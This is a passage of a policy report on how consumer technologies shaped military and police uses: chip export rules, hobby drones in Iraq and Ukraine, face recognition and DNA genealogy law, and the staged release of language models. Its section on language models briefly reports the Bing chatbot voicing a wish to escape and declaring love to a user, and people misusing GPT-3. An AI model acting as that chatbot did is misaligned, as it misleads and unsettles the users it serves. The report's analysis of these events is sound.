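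On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim rule about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates this to about 750 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and it repeals a broader system from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

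The repeated figure of 12 million TPP implies about 16,000 for each H200, more than three times the ceiling for exempt gaming cards. An official may therefore license a data-centre chip far more powerful than a gaming card that someone else is on trial for smuggling. The government learns who the buyer is through licensing but not through a shop sale, so treating the two chips differently is less contradictory than it sounds.

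### From camera drones to pilot tests

Large military drones came before consumer ones. The United States was flying the Predator over the Balkans in the 1990s and armed it in 2001. Small, cheap drones with four rotors developed separately. They needed light batteries, tiny motion sensors, cameras and radios, and the smartphone industry had already brought down the price of most of these. In 2013 DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, began selling the Phantom, a $679 drone that a beginner could fly straight out of the box. DJI soon dominated the world market.

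In 2012 Congress barred the US Federal Aviation Administration from making new rules for model aircraft flown for fun. But as sales grew and pilots reported drones near airports, the agency required owners to register any drone heavier than 250 grams, starting in December 2015. A hobbyist sued and won in May 2017, but Congress restored the requirement that December. Commercial pilots have had to pass a test since 2016, and hobbyists a simpler one since 2021. Most registered drones must now also broadcast their position and the pilot's under a system called Remote ID.

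The weight limit influenced drone design. In 2019 DJI launched the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams, just under the limit. As with the RTX 4090D, a regulatory limit determined one of its main specifications.

### Islamic State

By then Islamic State, the armed group that held parts of Iraq and Syria, had used shop-bought drones as weapons. In October 2016 explosives hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it in northern Iraq. Within months the group was dropping small grenades from camera drones during the battle for Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, then head of American special operations forces, said that on one day about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance almost stopped.

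Many of these weapons were consumer drones with a release mechanism attached. Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center later traced how the group bought equipment through front companies from ordinary suppliers in several countries. The group had no aircraft industry and no government willing to arm it. Without the hobby market, it might have built a few crude drones, but it could hardly have kept dozens in the air.

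### Millions of drones in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used DJI's Mavic drones, which cost around $2,000 each, to find targets and drop grenades. From 2023 another hobby product, the first-person-view (FPV) racing drone, became more important. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone's nose. With an explosive charge attached, an FPV drone becomes a guided missile that usually costs a few hundred dollars.

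Ukraine's drone production grew quickly. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year. The defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, or around $580 each.

FPV drones cost more to use than their unit price suggests. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated early in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets. At that rate, Ukraine spends about $1,450 to $2,900 on drones for each one that reaches its target, and it often takes several of those to destroy a tank. This is still very cheap for a guided weapon. Watling and Reynolds also estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

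Most of the basic technology came from hobbyists. Racing drones supplied the frame, the motors and the radio and video links, and volunteers had already written free software to keep drones stable. Some people who raced drones before the war later trained soldiers. In its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, Ukraine used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists started in the 2000s.

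Using these drones in the war required changes that hobbyists had never needed. Engineers on both sides fitted warheads and fuses and repeatedly changed radio frequencies to avoid jamming. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre many kilometres long, which jammers can't affect. Other drones can lock on to a target by camera for the last few hundred metres, so they can still hit it if the pilot loses contact. Armies also had to learn how to supply units with thousands of drones a week and use them together with artillery. Cheap parts alone don't explain these changes, and most armies that could have bought the same parts before 2022 didn't.

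The Switchblade 300, a small tube-launched military drone that explodes on impact, gives some idea of what would have happened without the hobby market. The United States sent Ukraine several hundred in 2022, and each cost tens of thousands of dollars. Without cheaper hobby parts, armies would probably still have adopted small attack drones, but in the thousands rather than the millions, and much of their effect in Ukraine comes from numbers. By 2025 military orders were large enough on their own to lower costs under Wright's law, so the war depended less on hobbyists' spending.

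### China controls the parts

Ukraine and Russia both relied on Chinese components. DJI stopped selling to either country in April 2022, but dealers elsewhere continued to supply both. In September 2023, China introduced export controls on more capable drones and on parts such as certain engines, thermal cameras and radios. It also put temporary controls on some consumer drones, which it lifted a year later, but it kept a ban on exporting any civilian drone for military use.

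Such a ban is hard to enforce because the same motor can power a racing drone or an attack drone. The controls raised prices and caused delays, and Ukrainian firms began to make more parts themselves. In March 2025 one of them, Vyriy, delivered a batch of 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. Ukraine's industry as a whole still needed Chinese batteries, magnets and electronics, so China, which had the largest consumer drone industry, had gained influence over a war it was not fighting in.

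### America's ban on new foreign drones

The United States had the same dependence. In August 2017 the army told its units to stop using DJI products over fears about data security, and later laws extended such restrictions to the rest of the federal government. The public could still buy new models until late 2025.

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve almost any device that emits radio waves, added all foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of security risks. New models can no longer get approval, so nobody may import or sell them. Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones* describes several exceptions. Toys of up to 150 grams are exempt if they fly low and have no wifi. Models that the Pentagon has already cleared, or that contain enough American parts, are exempt until 2028. Other makers can apply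 for approval if they promise to move production to the United States. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* reported that a company called Dronus obtained one of these approvals in October 2026.

President Trump added tariffs from September 2026, generally 25 per cent on drones under 25 kilograms and 100 per cent on heavier ones and any with thermal cameras. The FCC has also proposed two bans on models it had already approved. One would cover "military-grade" drones, including any that can spray hazardous substances, detect heat or operate in a swarm, so it would affect farmers and fire brigades. The other would apply to nine companies, several of which officials suspect of selling DJI products under other brands (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*). Neither ban would stop people from flying drones they already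 own, a point the lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht makes about the second in *Rupprecht Law* (sUAS News, 2026). Permanent rules for already approved equipment were still pending on 10 November 2026 (Legal 500, *Covered List Roundup*, 2026).

At the same time, the government made exports easier. Since August 2026, national-security controls have applied only to drones that can fly for at least three hours, up from 30 minutes. Together, these policies look like an attempt to build an American version of the civilian industry that gave China its advantage. Based on Wright's law, this will probably be expensive at first, because DJI has already made millions of drones and its new competitors start much higher on the cost curve. They also face tariffs on some of the imported parts they need.

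### Did the hobby rules matter in war?

Registration and pilot tests had no visible effect on the fighting, because they applied to American airspace and did not bind Islamic State or the Russian army. The rules also did not keep the consumer market small enough to prevent prices from falling.

DJI built no-fly zones into its drones' software to satisfy aviation authorities, keeping the drones out of restricted areas such as airports. In 2017 it extended them to conflict areas in Iraq and Syria. Islamic State could get round them with altered software or home-made drones, so they were probably a minor obstacle.

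DJI's tracking signal was more dangerous. In October 2017, as governments were calling for a way to identify hobby drones, the company introduced AeroScope, a receiver that let police and airports pick up the signal from DJI drones and see where the pilot was. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, complained publicly that Russian forces were using AeroScope to direct missiles. DJI said it could not switch the signal off. It had also claimed that the signal was encrypted, but later admitted that it was not.

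Soldiers on both sides responded by installing modified software that disabled the broadcast. FPV drones never sent a tracking signal, because the people who assembled them from racing parts had no reason to include one.

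## Face recognition and consumer DNA tests, 2008–2026

People posted photographs online and uploaded DNA data for ordinary purposes, such as looking for relatives, and the police later searched both. Taking back a posted photograph, or DNA data that a cousin uploaded, is much harder than stopping a drone's tracking signal, which soldiers could do by changing the drone's software.

### The failure of Pay By Touch

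Pay By Touch, a Californian company, let shoppers pay by putting a finger on a scanner at the till. It raised $340 million and signed up millions of customers, according to the law firm Drinker Biddle (2019), but went bankrupt and closed in March 2008. On 30 May, Representative Kathy Ryg told the Illinois House that a court had just approved the sale of the company's database, and that customers of Shell, Jewel-Osco and other chains were wondering what would happen to their data. Her bill on biometric data (body measurements that identify a person) then passed by 113 votes to none (Illinois House of Representatives, *Transcription Debate*, 2008).

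Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. The company must also explain why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and it may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* does not apply to public agencies, or to contractors while they work for state or local government. An earlier Senate text would have covered public agencies from 2011 but excused them from the consent rule, the main requirement, when they were investigating crimes. Police would therefore have been exempt from that rule in criminal investigations under either version.

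Few cases have such a clear record of a consumer product leading to a law. Illinois might have passed some biometrics law anyway, since Texas did in 2009. But only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, whereas the Illinois law lets individuals sue, and individuals brought the cases against Facebook and Clearview AI.

### Facebook's photo tags

In 2010 Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, which guessed which of a user's friends appeared in a photo. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Facebook's Article III Argument; Biometric Lawsuit Will Proceed* describes how the software compared the faces in each picture with stored templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face. Illinois users sued in 2015 because Facebook had not asked for their consent. Facebook replied that they had suffered no real harm. A federal appeal court disagreed in Justia's *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* (2019),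 holding that making a template without consent invades a person's private affairs.

The trial judge rejected a first settlement of $550 million as too low and approved one of $650 million in February 2021. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), about 22 per cent of those eligible made a claim, and each claimant would receive at least $345. Facebook also agreed to delete the Illinois users' templates unless they consented, and to turn face recognition off by default worldwide. That November it shut the system down and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. The collapse of a fingerprint payment company in 2008 had led to the Illinois law behind the case, and so to these changes at Facebook.

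The law had two gaps. Claims failed for people who appeared in the photos but had no Facebook accounts, Courthouse News reported. The law also protects templates but not photographs, which its definition of biometric data expressly excludes. The pictures stayed online after Facebook deleted its templates, and anyone with suitable software could make new templates from them.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, had already done so. Its software copies photos from public web pages and makes a template of each face. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company says its sources include news media, mugshot websites and public social media. Clearview AI had about 3 billion images when the *New York Times* revealed the company's work in January 2020. By 2026 it had more than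 60 billion, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen 'tactical targeting,' 'counter-network analysis' with Clearview AI*.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview under the Illinois act in May 2020. The parties settled two years later, and a judge signed the order on 11 May 2022. The terms of the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* differ greatly among Clearview's possible customers.

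| Customer | Access to Clearview's database |
|---|---|
| Most private companies and individuals in the United States | Barred permanently |
| Banks exempt from the Illinois act | Allowed, but barred in Illinois for five years |
| Illinois police and other state and local agencies | Barred for five years |
| Police and other agencies in other states | Allowed |
| Federal agencies, including in Illinois | Allowed |

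The bar on Illinois police expires in May 2027. Clearview had to delete the templates it made while it still had private customers, but it could make them again for its government work, because the Illinois act exempts government contractors. Illinois residents can block searches for their own faces only by sending Clearview a photograph. The company's lawyer called the settlement "a huge win" that required no changes to its business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*.

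Clearview told a court in 2020, in an earlier Illinois case, that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts. The law therefore changed the company mostly by pushing it out of the private market and towards government. A lawyer for Clearview recently said that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies and that the rest work in law enforcement or national security, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. One client is the US Army's 1st Special Forces Command, which wants to identify "high-value targets" from social media photos and has a contract for only five licences (Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations*).

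### What social media added to police searches

The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, started using face recognition in 2001, before Facebook existed. In 2016 researchers at Georgetown University estimated that American police could search the faces of half the country's adults, largely through driving-licence photos. New York's police department carried out about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, and its own software searches arrest photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. Without Facebook and similar sites, police would still have had the technology, but they would have found it harder to identify foreigners and people who had never been arrested or held a licence.

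A bigger database also contains more lookalikes. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 100 million pairs of strangers. A search of 10 million arrest photos would then produce a false match about one time in ten. A search of 50 billion images would produce about 500 false matches, although many of those would be photos of the same people. Every match is false if the culprit is not in the database.

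### Wrongful arrests

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after software matched his driving-licence photo to footage of a man stealing watches. The city later paid him $300,000 and stopped making arrests based only on face recognition, according to Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her*. Williams's photo came from a government file, so his case did not involve consumer data.

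In 2025 an investigator in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photo on a bank thief's fake identity card through Clearview's face recognition software (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, according to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. West Fargo's police reportedly considered the match too weak to bring charges, but a detective in neighbouring Fargo obtained an arrest warrant. Lipps spent 163 days in jail, from 14 July to 24 December, before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts.

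Fargo's former police chief later admitted that his officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage (Origo, *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt*, 2026). Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million, but not the company that supplied the match.

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knows of at least 16 such arrests in the United States, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*. The true number is probably higher, because police sometimes deliberately keep no record of using the software, according to an ACLU lawyer quoted in the same article.

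### City bans and European rules

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Boston, Portland and others followed, mostly because of concerns about racial bias and surveillance rather than anything Facebook had done. Police can easily get round such limits by asking another agency to run the search. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other forces to run at least five searches for them. New York restricts police use of face recognition but does not ban it. An investigator there had a fire department official run a Clearview search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator, which a judge found clearly broke police policy.

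Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. Unlike the Illinois act, this ban does not exempt companies that work for the police, though the AI Act does not cover military and national security uses. Clearview had some influence on the EU debate. A 2021 European Parliament resolution named the company and called for a ban on police use of private face databases.

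The AI Act also bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes the Act lists. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The rules for searching recorded images are looser and do not apply yet.

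### How a cousin's DNA test can identify a killer

The Golden State Killer murdered at least 13 people and raped dozens in California between 1974 and 1986. Police had his DNA, but he was not in their database. The database would also have been little help in finding his distant relatives, because police DNA profiles cover only about 20 places in the genome, enough to recognise a person or a very close relative. Consumer tests cover several hundred thousand places and can show that two people inherited the same stretch of DNA from a distant ancestor.

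Investigators used old crime-scene evidence to make a DNA profile like those from consumer tests, and uploaded it to GEDmatch, a free website where people who have taken different companies' tests can look for relatives. They found distant cousins of the killer, worked back to their shared ancestors, and traced those ancestors' descendants through public records, looking for men of the right age who had lived near the crimes. This led them to Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer. DNA they collected from his car door and his rubbish matched the killer's, and they arrested him in April 2018. He pleaded guilty two years later. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2020 that investigators had also searched two commercial databases, FamilyTreeDNA and MyHeritage.

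DeAngelo had not needed to take a test himself. On average, kth cousins share a fraction 2^−(2k+1) of their DNA, which is about 0.8 per cent for third cousins. That is usually enough for a consumer test to detect. If a person has n relatives this close or closer, and a share f of the population is in the database, the chance of finding at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table assumes 200 such relatives, a plausible number for an American.

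| Share of the population in the database | Chance of finding at least one relative |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 2% | 98% |

The formula treats relatives as deciding independently whether to take a test, but some families and ethnic groups take many more tests than others. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues still obtained similar results from real data in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018). In a database of 1.28 million people, about 60 per cent of searches for Americans of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative. The researchers estimated that such a match leaves about 850 possible people, and that knowing the target's sex, approximate age and home area to within 100 miles cuts this to about 17.

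Consent rules like those in Illinois work poorly for DNA searches, because a customer who agrees to a search also exposes hundreds of relatives who were never asked. Consumer testing also affected police use of DNA more than social media affected face recognition, because police had no comparable DNA collection of their own and could hardly have persuaded a million innocent people to contribute to one.

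### How the sites and lawmakers responded

After the arrest, GEDmatch changed its terms to allow police searches for murder and sexual assault. It then made an exception for a violent assault in Utah, and users objected. In May 2019 it excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in, which cut the number of profiles available to police from about a million to zero. By the end of the year, fewer than 200,000 people had opted in. The opt-in rule did not fully protect the other users, since a Florida judge had let a detective search the whole database with a warrant.

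FamilyTreeDNA cooperates with police and lets customers opt out, while the two largest companies, Ancestry and 23andMe, say they resist police requests unless the law compels them.

The US Department of Justice adopted an interim policy in 2019 that limits these searches mainly to violent crimes and unidentified remains, and requires investigators to try the police database first. In 2021 Maryland began requiring a judge's approval and limited searches to sites that tell users about police access and obtain their consent. Montana passed a law that year generally requiring a warrant. Unlike the Illinois act, these laws directly regulate what the police do. But when 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, with data on about 15 million people, its customers faced the same uncertainty as Pay By Touch's had in 2008.

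### Did unlocking phones by face make people accept police use?

Police had been using face recognition for 16 years when Apple introduced Face ID, which unlocks a phone by scanning its owner's face, in November 2017. That timing is a problem for the common claim that Face ID made people comfortable with the technology and so more willing to let police use it. The two uses also differ, because the phone checks one face against a template that stays on the device, while police search for a stranger among millions.

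San Francisco's politicians treated police use of face recognition differently from consumer use. They banned police use when many residents already had Face ID. They then discovered that the ban might also cover the city's own iPhones, and amended it to allow the phones.

The survey evidence is weak. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka et al., 2021) surveyed more than 6,000 people in four countries. About two-thirds of Chinese respondents accepted face recognition, compared with about half in Britain and the United States and under 40 per cent in Germany. Many Chinese consumers were already using face recognition to pay for shopping, which fits the claim that consumer use increases acceptance, but this is only a correlation. China also differs from the other countries in its politics, media and how freely people can criticise the police.

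Other surveys fit the claim less well. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) found that 70 per cent of people would allow police to use face recognition in criminal investigations, while 54 per cent supported its use to unlock phones. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, 56 per cent of Americans trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly, and 36 per cent trusted technology companies to do so. If approval had spread from phones to policing, one would expect support for unlocking phones to be at least as high as support for police use.

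None of these surveys followed the same people before and after they began using Face ID, as a proper test would need to. Even if Face ID users were more supportive of police use of face recognition, that may be because people who already liked the technology were more likely to turn on Face ID.

Public support for police DNA searches depended heavily on the crime. Christi Guerrini and colleagues surveyed 1,587 Americans soon after DeAngelo's arrest for *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* (2018). About 80 per cent supported searches to catch violent criminals, but only 39 per cent supported them for non-violent crimes.

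## The public release of language models, 2019–2023

Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs before most people heard of it. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its first well-known language model publicly and limited its release. A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue almost any opening in fluent prose. The company worried that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing, so it published only a much smaller version. It called this decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could build their own copy.

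### GPT-2 in four sizes

In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release", which meant publishing larger and larger versions and giving people time to study each one. The versions grew from 124 million parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

Outside partners tested GPT-2 in the meantime. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

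OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but thought this too weak to rely on alone. To see why, suppose for illustration that 1 text in 100 is machine-written and that the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 written by machines and 495 written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

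By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not be aware of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 was achieving less and less. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Staged release also cannot be undone, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that leaked 12 days into its own staged release.

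### AI Dungeon and the paid GPT-3

The first popular product built on GPT-2 was AI Dungeon, a game launched in December 2019 by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. Players typed what their characters did, and the model wrote what happened next. Bicknell reports in *Latitude Games': AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* that the game had 100,000 players in its first week and more than a million six weeks later.

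OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, as an online service in June 2020. Customers could send it text and get text back, but could not download it. OpenAI gave three reasons: the fees would pay for research, few firms could afford to run so large a model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI also reviewed each application before launch. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 to produce a total of 4.5 billion words a day.

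AI Dungeon, a game built on OpenAI's language models, tested the company's controls on how customers used them. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that in April 2021 a new OpenAI monitoring system found some players prompting sexual stories about children. OpenAI had required most customers to use its content filters, but not Latitude, the game's maker. Latitude hurriedly added its own filter, which flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Latitude later apologised, in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, for banning some players over passages that the model had written. The extra data Latitude had used to train the model contained such material, and so did OpenAI's training data.

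Players had been posting warnings about these scenes since the game's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2. Public use exposed the fault quickly, but more than a year passed before anyone dealt with it properly.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) draws a more favourable conclusion from the same period. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for much more varied purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also capped the length of the model's answers to prevent long propaganda articles, but found in a trial that this had little effect on violations. Laboratory work alone would probably not have revealed either mistake.

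### ChatGPT and Bing

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a smaller technical advance than its reception suggested. It came from a series of models that had finished training early that year, and the main additions were further training for conversation and a free web page where anyone could use it. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview, warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and asked users to report problems. Staff bet on how many people would try it in the first week, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. Although OpenAI had been releasing language models for nearly four years, the highest guess was 100,000, and more than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days.

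On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing (Microsoft, 2023). Within days the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an exchange in which the chatbot's replies included a new name for itself (Sydney), a wish to escape the search engine and a declaration of love for him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. It soon limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. Only about 1 per cent of conversations had contained 50 or more messages, according to Microsoft, so long conversations had caused most of the embarrassment despite being rare.

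### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems so that developers and society can learn from each before the next. OpenAI made its main case for it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems generally smarter than people. OpenAI argued that planning without experience is unreliable because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. In its view, releasing weaker systems first provides that experience while mistakes do less harm, and avoids a situation in which there is only "one shot to get it right". It also gives the public and governments time to adapt and to write rules.

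The argument depends on progress being gradual. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which would justify treating even weak systems with great caution, as it had treated GPT-2. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that GPT-2's staged release was already iterative deployment, and a sensible precaution given what people knew at the time. According to Fortune (2025), he also worried that the company's new account favours release unless someone has overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. That would shift the burden of proof from the developer to its critics.

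### Competition, dangerous uses and the cost to users

Competitors also learn from a public release what sells. After ChatGPT's launch, Google declared a "code red" (Bove (2023), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*), and Nadella said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, and some of its staff called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" (Fortune (2023)). Google had worked on language models for years and would have released one eventually, as OpenAI can reply, but a race leaves less time for the learning that iterative deployment is supposed to provide. Restraint was possible. CSET researchers noted, in a study of how developers signal their intentions, that the AI company Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released something similar. OpenAI itself had listed "accelerating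 an unsafe race" among the reasons it might one day change course.

It is also doubtful that lessons from mild uses apply to dangerous ones. A little statistics shows part of the problem. If n independent uses pass without a serious failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that record (at 95 per cent confidence) satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

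After a million harmless conversations, the true rate of serious failures could still be about 3 in a million, or 300 in every 100 million. This calculation assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to a more capable model, or to an army using the same model to choose targets.

MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that scientific curiosity is no reason to run an experiment that might kill everyone. It also objects that "continuous" progress can still be very fast, and notes that OpenAI expects a few years of AI to change the world more than the past five centuries have. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and says it may test riskier systems in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users, as it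 and other developers did in 2026. This answers much of the objection, but it means not releasing to the public the systems where mistakes would matter most.

The people harmed by these tests have usually not agreed to the risk. Microsoft said in its defence that such a product "can't be done solely in the lab", and most of the people who tried Bing's chatbot in February 2023 had at least joined a waiting list for a preview. But Microsoft had already tested it on users in India and Indonesia in November 2022, and The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* argues that the company therefore knew about the outbursts before the wider launch. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Business Today (2023).

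In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that the Indian test had also bypassed a safety board the two companies ran together (Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*). Microsoft has said the board reviewed GPT-4, the model behind Bing's chatbot. Both could be true if the test came before the review.

The Bing launch does little to support learning by release, because Microsoft already had the evidence and launched anyway. It better supports keeping the model on the developer's own computers. Collingridge's dilemma hardly applied, because Microsoft could cap conversations for every user at once within two weeks.

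### Italy and China

Governments reacted to ChatGPT within months. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited a leak of some users' chat titles and payment details, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to training and an age check. Consumer use clearly caused the order, but the authority applied existing law, the EU's general privacy rules, which had been in effect since 2018. It had taken similar action against Replika, a companion chatbot, in February.

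China would have regulated chatbots without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably brought a separate set of rules forward, even though OpenAI did not offer the service there. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, Chinese regulators adopted rules on "deep synthesis", which covered software that generates text, including dialogue. The country's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, soon after Baidu launched a rival to ChatGPT, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They require providers to use lawful training data, keep banned political content out of the answers and, if the service could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment.

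The final Chinese rules were looser than the draft. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a hospital or an arms maker using a model internally is not covered. The popularity of a consumer product thus led to a law about such products, which had little direct effect on high-stakes use.

### Hearings and an order in Washington

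On 16 May 2023, US Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a computer-made imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models, but Congress passed no such law.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The order also went well beyond consumer chatbots by directing agencies to assess AI's risks to critical infrastructure and to prepare a policy on its military and intelligence uses. The White House had published a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, mostly about automated decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and health. Without ChatGPT, the White House would probably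 have issued more non-binding guidance, but seems unlikely to have required reports on the largest models so soon.

### The EU drafts before and after ChatGPT

The EU offers the best test, because it was already writing its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and the successive drafts survive.

| Text | Date | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | No separate rules; most duties depend on the intended use |
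| Slovenian presidency draft | November 2021 | Outside the law unless someone gives the system a regulated purpose |
| French presidency draft | May 2022 | Some safety duties for systems that could serve high-risk uses |
| Council position | December 2022 | Similar duties, with details left to the Commission |
| Parliament position | June 2023 | Duties for every "foundation model", whatever its use |
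| Final act | June 2024 | Duties for every general-purpose model, and more for those with "systemic risk" |

The Council, which represents the member governments, formally adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. But ambassadors had settled the text on 18 November, so it belongs with the earlier drafts.

Those drafts already contained two ideas that people often credit to ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal required chatbots to make clear to users that they were dealing with a machine, and by May 2022 governments were discussing duties for general-purpose AI. But the Council's version let a developer avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. OpenAI could probably have exempted ChatGPT by adding a paragraph to its usage policy.

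After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, EU lawmakers added duties to the draft AI Act that applied to general-purpose models themselves. The European Parliament named ChatGPT when it announced its position, which would have required developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, but the final act kept the rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

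The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate of this quantity is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word-pieces in training.

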